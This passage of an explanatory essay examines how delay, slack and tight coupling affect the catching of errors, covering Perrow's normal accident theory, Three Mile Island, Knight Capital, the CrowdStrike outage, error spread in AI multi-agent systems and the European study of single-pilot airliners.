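A second approval stops some good decisions, while a delay only makes them late. Let *c* be the loss from holding up a good decision for an hour, and suppose that one decision in a hundred is as bad as the water company's. A 28-hour delay saves 28*r* on the bad decision and loses 28*c* on each of the 99 good ones, so it is worth having only if *r* is more than 99 times *c*. In the simple version of the model, a 72-hour delay saves no more than 28*r* but loses 72*c* on each good decision, so *r* would have to be more than about 255 times *c*.

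Delaying only the decisions that are likely to be wrong holds up fewer sound ones. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent and a bank holds them all, it delays 99 honest payments for every fraud. If it holds only suspicious payments, and one in ten of these is fraudulent, it delays nine honest payments for every fraud. During the hold, a customer who has believed a fraudster on the phone may have second thoughts or mention the payment to a relative, and the bank can ring to ask what it is for. But the nine honest customers still have to wait, and one of them may be buying a house.

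In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than a mistake. A patient whose heart has stopped will die if doctors wait for a committee to agree on the dose, so they act at once and accept that they will make more errors. Someone whose former partner has threatened to kill her may want a gun today. The homicide figures of Luca and colleagues include people who died because they could not get a gun in time, so the estimated reduction already accounts for those deaths. It doesn't include the fear of those who waited and survived, or any injuries they suffered.

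Medical approvals are harder to judge, because approving a drug too early or too late can kill people, but only the deaths from approving too early are easy to see. Another year of study may reveal a dangerous side effect. If the drug turns out to be safe and effective, it would have saved some of the patients who died that year, but their deaths will be recorded as deaths from the disease.

Some delay adds no scrutiny. An insurer may take two weeks to approve a scan but spend only ten minutes checking the request, which sits in a pile the rest of the time. Such piles grow quickly when reviewers are busy. If a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour on average and requests arrive at random, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average time to an answer of 1/(10 − *n*) hours, where *n* is the number that arrive per hour. The average is half an hour when eight requests arrive per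 hour, two hours when 9.5 do, and ten hours when 9.9 do, although the review itself still takes about six minutes.

People who have waited long enough look for a way round the delay. They mark routine requests as urgent, or ask a friendly colleague to sign without reading. Citigroup's staff were working round a delay when they made the $81 trillion error.

A long delay that people evade can catch fewer errors than a shorter one that they follow. With the water company's random detection times, a 72-hour delay catches about 94 percent of errors before they take effect. If people put a fifth of their decisions into effect immediately, the delay catches only about 75 percent, and fewer if those decisions contain more errors than the rest. A 48-hour delay that everyone follows would catch 84 percent.

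## Tight coupling, slack and recovery time

A bank can hold a payment for a day, but a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat while its operators work out what is wrong. The American sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why some systems give people time to correct mistakes and others don't. He developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to the theory, some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it.

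### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Engineers add safeguards against the failures they can foresee, but two or more small failures may combine in a way nobody foresaw. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts affect each other in ways that operators did not expect or cannot see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm another is complex in this sense, because a fault in the first step can disturb the second. Perrow calls a system such as an assembly line *linear*, because a failure in the middle has no unexpected effect on a failure near the end.

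There are too many combinations of failures for designers to test them all and find the dangerous ones. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million sets of three, and most of these combinations are harmless.

*Tight coupling* means that one event leads quickly to the next, with few substitutes and little *slack*. Slack is spare time, staff, stock or money that lets a process absorb a disturbance. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, explains that events count as slow or fast relative to how long people take to think. Wiener made the same comparison. Perrow contrasts tight and loose coupling as follows.

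| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| The steps have a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method works | Other methods are available |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | Spare resources are possible |
| The only buffers and backups are those that designers built in | Other buffers and backups happen to be available |
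| Substitutes are few and planned | Other substitutes happen to be available |

A hospital pharmacy is loosely coupled in most of these ways. A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can fill others while she waits for the doctor to call back. The doctor may be able to prescribe a different drug. If the pharmacy runs out, a ward upstairs may have some left over, though nobody put it there as a backup. Reactor operators have fewer options. The fuel continues to give off heat after a shutdown, and they must keep water flowing over it with whatever pumps and valves the plant has.

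Perrow placed systems on a chart according to both properties.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, the people in charge may be unable to stop the flood, but they understand what is happening. At a university, people often don't foresee the effects of a decision, but they can usually reverse it, and they can usually find a substitute if a lecturer is absent. Operators of a complex, tightly coupled system may face a problem that they don't understand and don't have time to work out. Perrow argued that society should abandon, scale back or redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

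Perrow also thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage, because they need central and local control at the same time. Tight coupling means the response must be fast, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when small faults combine in odd ways, only the operators on the spot can make sense of them. He saw no clear way to have both kinds of control without an expensive redesign.

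Any system with a constant chance of an accident, however small, will have one if it runs for long enough, so an accident can be "inevitable" and still be very rare. If each of 400 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of melting down in any year, the world would see a meltdown about every 25 years, compared with about every 2,500 years if the chance were one in a million. Perrow's theory implies that the chance is above zero but gives no way to calculate it, and a government deciding whether to build reactors needs to know roughly how large it is.

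### Two hours at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, one loop of water carried heat away from the reactor, and a second loop turned that heat into steam for the turbine. At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps in the second loop stopped. The first loop heated up and its pressure rose, so a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down as designed, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

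Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been a minor nuisance. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and it was rising. They had learned in training not to let the system fill up, because its pressure would then be harder to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, one operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, so there seemed, from the gauge, to be plenty of water while the reactor was losing it.

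Operators in the control room had evidence of the leak, but about a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Eight minutes in, someone discovered that two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. The closed valves had little effect on the outcome but added to the confusion. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the bottom of the containment building. The drainpipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and a written procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But that pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, so the crew dismissed the reading.

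The operators could have stopped the loss of water at any time by closing a second valve on the same pipe. They closed it at 6:22, but some of the fuel rods had ruptured by about 6:00. The *recovery time*, the time between an error and the point when its harm can no longer be prevented or undone, was therefore about two hours at most.

That is much longer than the fourteen minutes Citigroup's London trader took to cancel his order. It is also double the one hour at which THERP's table gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failed diagnosis. One accident can't refute an average, but this one suggests that extra time helps much less once a crew has settled on the wrong explanation. The *Book Review* describes how people under pressure choose a tentative explanation, see a few results that fit it, and forget that it was tentative. Later evidence against it then seems merely mysterious to them.

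Perrow credits someone who had just arrived with the idea of closing the valve, which saved the rest of the core, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. If Perrow is right, the newcomer helped for the same reason an independent checker would, since he had not spent two hours believing that the reactor was full.

It is less clear that the accident was inevitable. The President's Commission on the accident blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that the operators' training had left them unprepared. Perrow himself writes that three of the four failures that combined that morning had happened before. The designers may not have foreseen the combination, but the company had earlier chances to fix the causes of some of those failures.

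### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one computer. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers over several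 days, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

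Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. It also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. When they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Like the reactor operators who cut the flow of water, the technicians misunderstood the system, and their actions made the damage worse.

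Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss grew steadily, as harm does in the toy model of delay, switching off the router after five minutes would have saved about $410 million. The actual saving might have been quite different, because it would have depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the unwanted shares.

The technician's error did no harm until the market opened, up to five days later. A colleague could have compared the eight servers at any time before then, and the SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight therefore had plenty of slack before 9:30 and almost none afterwards. Checking the servers would probably have taken a few minutes, but once trading began, Knight lost millions of dollars for every minute it spent finding the fault.

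Perrow distinguishes *system accidents*, in which several failures interact unexpectedly, from the much more common accidents in which a component fails. Knight's loss fits both descriptions. Decisions made in 2003, 2005 and 2012 combined in a way nobody at Knight had foreseen, but the last step was an ordinary omission that a routine check could have caught.

### CrowdStrike and staged release

A company can loosen the coupling between its errors and its customers by releasing changes to a few customers first. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, already did this with new versions of its program, but not with the data files it sent out between versions to help the program recognise new attacks.

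At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got past several checks. The definition of one type of file listed 21 inputs, but since February the program on customers' computers had supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file did require the program to read it, but an automated checker approved the file because it also expected 21 inputs. In THERP's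 terms the checker was highly dependent, because it was built on the same false assumption as the file. Loading the file on one real computer would probably have caught the fault, while running the checker again would not have.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Administrators had to repair each one by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days later. Computers that happened to be switched off during the 78 minutes were unaffected, which is the kind of accidental buffer Perrow had in mind.

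CrowdStrike now sends these files to a small group of computers first, then to larger and larger groups, waiting between groups to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected computers and the company had noticed the crashes before continuing, the July file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

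Staging catches a fault only if the fault can appear in an early stage. Knight also installed its new code in stages, but the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the early servers had no orders for it to process. Staging also means that CrowdStrike's last group of customers now waits longest for protection against a new attack.

### Organisations that seldom fail

From the 1980s, a group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to operate safely in conditions Perrow considered dangerous. They called these *high reliability organisations*. According to the summary in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), people in these organisations worry about small failures, distrust simple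 explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to whoever has the most experience. Weick thought that a shared culture of reliability would let an organisation combine central and local control, which Perrow considered nearly impossible.

Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation would pass this test. If a catastrophe is possible every second, a plant that has one every day still avoids 86,399 a day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and they point out that landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous by that standard.

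Their more important objection is that the organisations in these studies were neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Paula Consolini themselves wrote that the staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Perrow expected normal accidents only where people lack both time and understanding, so the safety of organisations that have both is not evidence against his theory.

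The clearest case is air traffic control, which Perrow used as an example of a system that people made safer by loosening its coupling. Separation rules and narrow routes helped keep aircraft out of each other's way. Leveson and colleagues add that controllers divide the airspace into sectors and limit what passes between them. The distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Two airliners heading towards each other, each flying at 900 kilometres an hour, would meet in 20 seconds if they were 10 kilometres apart, but in 100 seconds if they were 50 kilometres apart.

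This supports the claim that safe performance depends heavily on slack, but the researchers' advice is still useful because an organisation also has to use the slack it has. Knight had 89 minutes between the first of the 97 emails and the opening of the market, and a firm whose staff worried about small failures might have read one of them.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling increase risk. They reject his claim that accidents are inevitable in particular industries, partly because he never defined either property precisely. He also placed each industry at a single point on his chart, although engineers can build one chemical plant with far more slack than another. In a footnote, Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so,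 the chart can't be used to explain those accidents.

The accident records don't match the chart well either. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and that commercial aircraft seldom crash, although Perrow put both among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Mining, lower on the chart, has always been dangerous.

This comparison is not entirely fair to Perrow. His theory covers only system accidents, and he attributes most mining accidents to ordinary component failures. He rated manufacturing as loosely coupled, and Leveson and colleagues count chemical plants as dangerous examples of it, but his chart lists chemical plants separately among the riskier systems. Limiting the theory to system accidents makes it harder to test, though, because someone has to decide after each accident whether anybody could have foreseen it. Perrow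 himself judged that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were all avoidable and that none was truly a system accident.

A few researchers have tried to test Perrow's theory. Perrow cites Wolf and Berniker (1999), who measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and says their results support it. Such a study avoids the circularity only if the researchers rate each plant without knowing its accident record. Scott Sagan compared both theories with near misses in the American nuclear forces and judged that Perrow's fitted better. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could show either how lucky the forces were or how well their defences worked.

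Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would misread the date and that their failures would spread. Perrow notes that many small systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. He concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, although extensive repairs beforehand also helped.

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is needlessly pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. They agree that redundancy can backfire. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats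 without knowing why the ship might sink.

Perrow accepted much of this. He wrote that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become less so, and that nuclear plants might too. Both sides agree that efficiency often requires tight coupling. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much efficiency people would have to give up, and whether they would do it.

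### What researchers have inferred about AI

Scharre (2016) applied the idea to autonomous machines before AI agents were in common use. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, he examined the risk of catastrophic accidents with future weapons that choose their own targets. As Gizmodo reported, he warned that large numbers of them might attack their own side because of a software error or an unexpected interaction, and that there were too many possible interactions to check. He thought people could reduce this risk but that it "never can be entirely eliminated". That is probably true, but like Perrow's "inevitable", it leaves the size of the remaining risk unspecified.

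*Normal* can also be the wrong word for an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system, because people who consider an accident inevitable might overlook how it could have been prevented. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software, describes how a Patriot missile defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. Its computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

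*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) combines Perrow's theory with an explanation of the Challenger disaster called *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a breach of safety rules because it has not yet led to disaster. The paper argues that this is now happening in AI development. The two explanations call for different remedies. If AI companies have drifted away from good rules, they can return to them, but if their systems are too complex and tightly coupled, following the rules more strictly won't be enough.

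*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Perrow and Leveson to argue that improving an AI model's performance does not by itself make the system around it safe. Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended.

According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a human colleague might question a dubious result, but an AI agent typically accepts it and builds on it, and so does the next agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents often lose track of the overall goal, which lets such errors spread unchecked. Suppose ten agents work in sequence and each introduces an error in 2 percent of tasks. If no agent catches any errors, about 18 percent of the finished tasks will contain one. If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, about 4 percent will.

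*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a related risk, "Strong Coupling", in which agents are so similar, and rely on each other so much, that bad behaviour spreads among them. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling because such agents could still wait a day between steps, which would give people time to intervene.

There is some evidence that these failures occur in practice. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites a dataset by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven systems for coordinating agents. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure, including missing quality checks and errors that pass from agent to agent, and concluded that better models alone would not remove them all. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy, with the final answer decided by consensus. If five copies of an agent each err independently in 5 percent of tasks, a majority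 will be wrong in only about 0.12 percent. But if a shared weakness makes all five give the same answer in one task out of ten, the figure rises to about 0.6 percent.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes norms for researchers that resemble Weick's principles for high reliability organisations, such as a preoccupation with failure. It cites nuclear plants and air traffic control as organisations that consistently avoid catastrophe. Worrying about failure is probably good advice in any laboratory. But air traffic controllers have slack and understand their technology well, so their record is weak evidence that the same habits would protect people working with AI systems they understand much less.

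*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites Perrow more cautiously and warns that applying his theory to a particular AI system requires an account of the relevant interactions. Two companies might use the same model to handle refunds. At one, the agent prepares payments overnight and the bank releases them at noon. At the other, the agent pays customers immediately and passes each payment on to a second agent that reorders stock. Staff at the first company can catch a mistake by reading the list of payments in the morning. By then, the same mistake at the second company may already have filled a warehouse with unneeded stock.

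## Two pilots or one in airliners

An airliner's crew cannot pause the flight to review their decisions, so they have to catch mistakes as they fly. Airlines rely mainly on a second pilot for this. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft, usually through the autopilot. The *pilot monitoring* watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, handles much of the communication and speaks up if something looks wrong.

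Suppose an air traffic controller tells a crew to climb to 34,000 feet, and the pilot flying sets the autopilot to 36,000. The pilot monitoring heard the same instruction, so she can spot the wrong setting and challenge it before the aircraft climbs too high. She also shares the work when something breaks and can take over if her colleague collapses.

Taking over from a pilot and checking the pilot's decisions require different abilities. An autopilot can keep the aircraft level while the pilot is unconscious, but it will also fly to the wrong airport if the pilot programs it to. A machine might therefore replace the second pilot as a backup but not as a checker.

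### Solo cruise and single-pilot flight

Proposals for smaller crews come in two forms. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, or solo cruise for short, two pilots take off and land together, but one may leave to sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot flies the whole way, with no second pilot on board to wake.

Current European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Many smaller aircraft already fly with one pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, explain that regulators accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

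An airliner's cockpit doesn't always have two alert pilots. European guidance allows one pilot to nap there for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Some long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. Solo cruise would let a crew of two take turns too, with breaks of two to two and a half hours.

### How the European study worked

EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, of whether either arrangement could be as safe as two pilots. The final reports came out in June 2025. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers solo cruise, and the report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck covers single-pilot flight.

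The researchers first described how two pilots handle a range of situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a fire. For each situation, they asked what would change if one pilot were asleep and what might make up for it. They used earlier literature, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic simulators. The first experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and emergencies that began while one pilot was alone.

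The researchers based their conclusions about single-pilot flight on a review of literature and existing operations in small aircraft, and on the results for solo cruise. These conclusions are more preliminary because neither simulator experiment tested a whole flight with one pilot.

### When a pilot falls ill

American accident data from the 1980s suggest how much a second pilot matters when the first is incapacitated. In charter and other on-demand flights, 32 such cases led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. In all 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft.

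The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Accident records may leave out lone pilots who felt faint for a minute and then landed safely. Charter aircraft of that period also lacked the automatic landing systems that some small aircraft have now. The 51 recoveries in a row also don't mean that a second pilot never fails. If second pilots failed one time in twenty, the chance of seeing no failures in 51 cases would still be about 7 percent (0.95⁵¹).

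Sudden medical incapacitation happens less than once per million flight hours. Milder problems are much more common. The 4,161 pilots who answered the European study's survey questions about incapacitation had noticed a colleague's "subtle" incapacitation about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average, or on one ten-hour flight in fifty. But the survey did not define the term, and the researchers assume that the answers include pilots who were merely very tired. The figure also leaves out cases that the colleague didn't notice.

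Even a pilot in the next seat takes time to notice a colleague's incapacitation. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute, a typical rate shortly before landing, loses about 1,000 feet in 90 seconds. During cruise, the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for much longer.

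A pilot who flies the whole flight alone would need far more automation than one who is alone only in the cruise. If the pilot became incapacitated during take-off or landing, the system would have to detect it almost instantly, then fly the aircraft to a suitable airport and land it. An aircraft that can do this hardly needs a pilot for ordinary flying. According to Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, the pilot would still be useful for deciding what to do in unforeseen situations, but only after long stretches of monitoring that many pilots would find boring.

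The study found no device that detects incapacitation as well as a colleague. A colleague can see sweating, closing eyes or a strange control input, and can ask whether anything is wrong. A camera might detect closing eyes, but sunglasses or poor light could prevent this. Cabin crew could check on the pilot instead, for example every 15 minutes. If a pilot is equally likely to collapse at any moment, they would take seven and a half minutes on average to notice, five times as long as in the 1971 study. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

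### When the other pilot is asleep

In solo cruise, the backup pilot is on board but slow to respond, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can impair a pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes. This lengthens the response time in the toy model of delay.

Some emergencies leave almost no time to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. Manufacturers can design the aircraft to start descending automatically, but Rutten, Zon and Roelen considered it unclear whether a sleeping pilot could get the mask on.

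Other emergencies leave enough time for the second pilot to recover from being woken, but some pilots won't wait that long. Most participants in the simulator had difficulty following a rule that kept a newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, and they found it especially unrealistic when that pilot was the captain. A captain who wakes up to an emergency will want to deal with it, and people judge their own grogginess poorly. A safety case that assumes a 35-minute wait may therefore depend on a rule that crews won't follow in an emergency.

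In a more encouraging simulator result, crews handled an engine fire just as well after breaking off a solo cruise as in a flight without this interruption. But the second pilot had already been awake and in the cockpit for a few minutes when the fire started, and few people took part. Crews also reported that they found it hard to work as a team again after one of them had been away. They had no specific procedure for briefing each other, so a better briefing might reduce this problem.

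A briefing can also make the returning pilot a worse checker. If the lone pilot says that the left engine is losing oil and they should land in Iceland, his colleague's check is primed, like most of those in the Sydney hospital. Rutten, Zon and Roelen recommend that the returning pilot first review the aircraft's status, using an automatic summary of what happened during the break as an aid. They propose this mainly to help the pilot catch up, but it might also make the second opinion more independent.

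### An error that nobody was there to catch

In one A350 exercise, a passenger became ill while one pilot was resting, and the pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together, using a standard method for comparing options and risks.

We can't infer from a single mistake how often lone pilots choose badly, or whether two pilots together would have chosen better from the start. It does illustrate how solo cruise delays a check, because the second pilot still caught the error, but later than she could have from the next seat. Such a delay could be fatal if the pilot has shut down the wrong system, though it does no harm if the airport is two hours away.

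A pilot alone can check his own work, but he is likely to miss his own mistakes because the same reasoning that led to an error can also affect the check. A computer could take over some of this checking, for example by comparing the altitude that a controller sent with the one that the pilot selected. It is much harder to build one that can judge whether a diversion makes sense given the weather, the remaining fuel and a passenger's condition. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected automatic cross-checks to work for some predictable tasks, but found no existing solution that made up for the missing pilot in general.

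Crews can also do some of the checking earlier. If both pilots agree on suitable diversion airports before one goes to sleep, the other has less to decide alone. Similarly, Knight Capital could have checked its servers before the market opened. Planning ahead works only for problems the crew can anticipate, however.

For other problems, the lone pilot can call for help. In the passenger exercise, pilots who expected the situation to get worse and ended the solo cruise early had less work than those who waited. But the lone pilot has to recognise when to call, and may already be tired or overloaded. The researchers could not give detailed criteria for this, because the right time also depends on the flight and on the pilot's condition.

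### Two tired pilots

A second pilot may not be alert. In October 2026, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, published a survey of 7,200 pilots in 32 countries. According to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026), 76 percent had experienced a *microsleep*, a brief, involuntary sleep, on duty in the previous month. More than half had flown when too exhausted to do so safely. Only one in three said they routinely reported being too tired to fly.

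These figures are self-reported, and a union body that campaigns on fatigue commissioned the survey. Exhausted pilots may also have been more willing to answer. Even if the true share were half as large, microsleeps would be common. Three-quarters is the share of pilots who reported microsleeps, not the share of flying time during which a pilot was asleep.

The chance that both pilots are inattentive at once depends on how closely their fatigue is related. Suppose each pilot is inattentive for 2 percent of a ten-hour night flight. If their lapses are independent, both are inattentive for 0.04 percent of the flight, or about 14 seconds. But they probably started work at the same hour, and they are flying through the same night, so their lapses may coincide more often. If there is a 16 percent chance that one pilot is inattentive when the other is, both are inattentive for 0.32 percent of the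 flight, or nearly two minutes.

Supporters of solo cruise can use this to argue for letting one pilot sleep properly. On a flight with ten hours of cruise, three pilots can each rest for 3 hours and 20 minutes if two are always at the controls. Two pilots who take turns alone can each rest for five hours, as can four who work in pairs. Waking up and briefings take some of this time, whatever the size of the crew.

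The awake pilot, however, has nobody to keep him alert. In the A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo part of the flight. Several pilots believed they had had microsleeps, and pilots at the controls reported boredom throughout. The workload was comfortable, so the problem was having too little to do. Rutten, Zon and Roelen could not say whether pilots would be better rested overall. If solo cruise makes both pilots fresher for the landing but leaves a drowsy one alone for hours beforehand, it might move the risk from the landing to the cruise.

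### What "not demonstrated" means

EASA compared solo cruise with the current cockpit and found that, within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". For single-pilot flight, the researchers concluded that several significant problems must be solved first, including pilot incapacitation, boredom and the loss of cross-checks.

The researchers did not establish that one pilot is as safe as two, partly because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would support a lone pilot. Nobody could therefore assess how well those systems would work, and they might be excellent. The researchers also did not find that flying with one pilot is unsafe, or that lone pilots have a higher accident rate.

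The researchers identified specific things that a second pilot does and looked for anything in or near today's cockpits that does them equally well. They found nothing that matches a second pilot at detecting subtle incapacitation or checking decisions. A lone pilot in a current airliner would therefore lose some protection, though nobody knows how many extra accidents would follow.

Proving directly that one pilot is as safe as two would take an enormous amount of data. If 20 pilots each flew a simulated emergency alone and none made a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that single-pilot flights have fewer than one fatal accident per million, airlines would need about three million of them without a fatal accident. Regulators can't collect that much data before they allow the flights, so they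 have to infer the overall risk from factors such as detection times and the reliability of each backup.

They also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. With two pilots as the existing standard, uncertainty counts against a smaller crew. This is sensible when an error could kill 300 people, but it could also delay a better arrangement for years because nobody can prove it is better. EASA required at least equal safety in its own test, so it did not assess whether a small extra risk would be worth the saving.

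### What each side wants

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. It quotes Airbus as saying that crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, which draws on a Reuters report, adds that the change would help with a pilot shortage and give pilots better rest than a nap in the cockpit. Some long flights could carry two pilots instead of three or four. The manufacturers also proposed that pilots who fly alone meet higher health and experience standards.

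Supporters of single-pilot airliners can point to existing automation. Some aircraft can descend by themselves after losing cabin pressure, avoid other traffic or land when the pilot cannot. These systems don't get tired, but pilots who rely on them may practise manual flying less and understand less of what the aircraft is doing when they have to take over.

Solo cruise may not save airlines money. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no saving unless regulators extended the limits on pilots' working hours for it, and they found no sign that regulators would. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. The saving from smaller crews on the longest flights therefore seems to depend on a second rule change, which would raise its own questions about fatigue.

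Pilots' unions reject both arrangements. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, calls the shared judgement of two pilots "irreplaceable" in its *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025). It has campaigned with European and international pilots' groups since June 2023 under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two". According to FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, the German union Vereinigung Cockpit argues that a lone pilot has far more to do in a critical situation and that no system will be able to replace that pilot in the foreseeable future. The union also disputes the claim that smaller crews would reduce fatigue.

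Both sides have money at stake. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the ECA describing the push for smaller crews as "driven by commercial interests". But fewer pilots per flight could also mean fewer jobs for the ECA's members, and FliegerWeb opens its article with that threat. The European study largely supports the unions on cross-checking, but their financial interest is a reason to be cautious about words like "irreplaceable", which rule out in advance any evidence that a machine might do as well.

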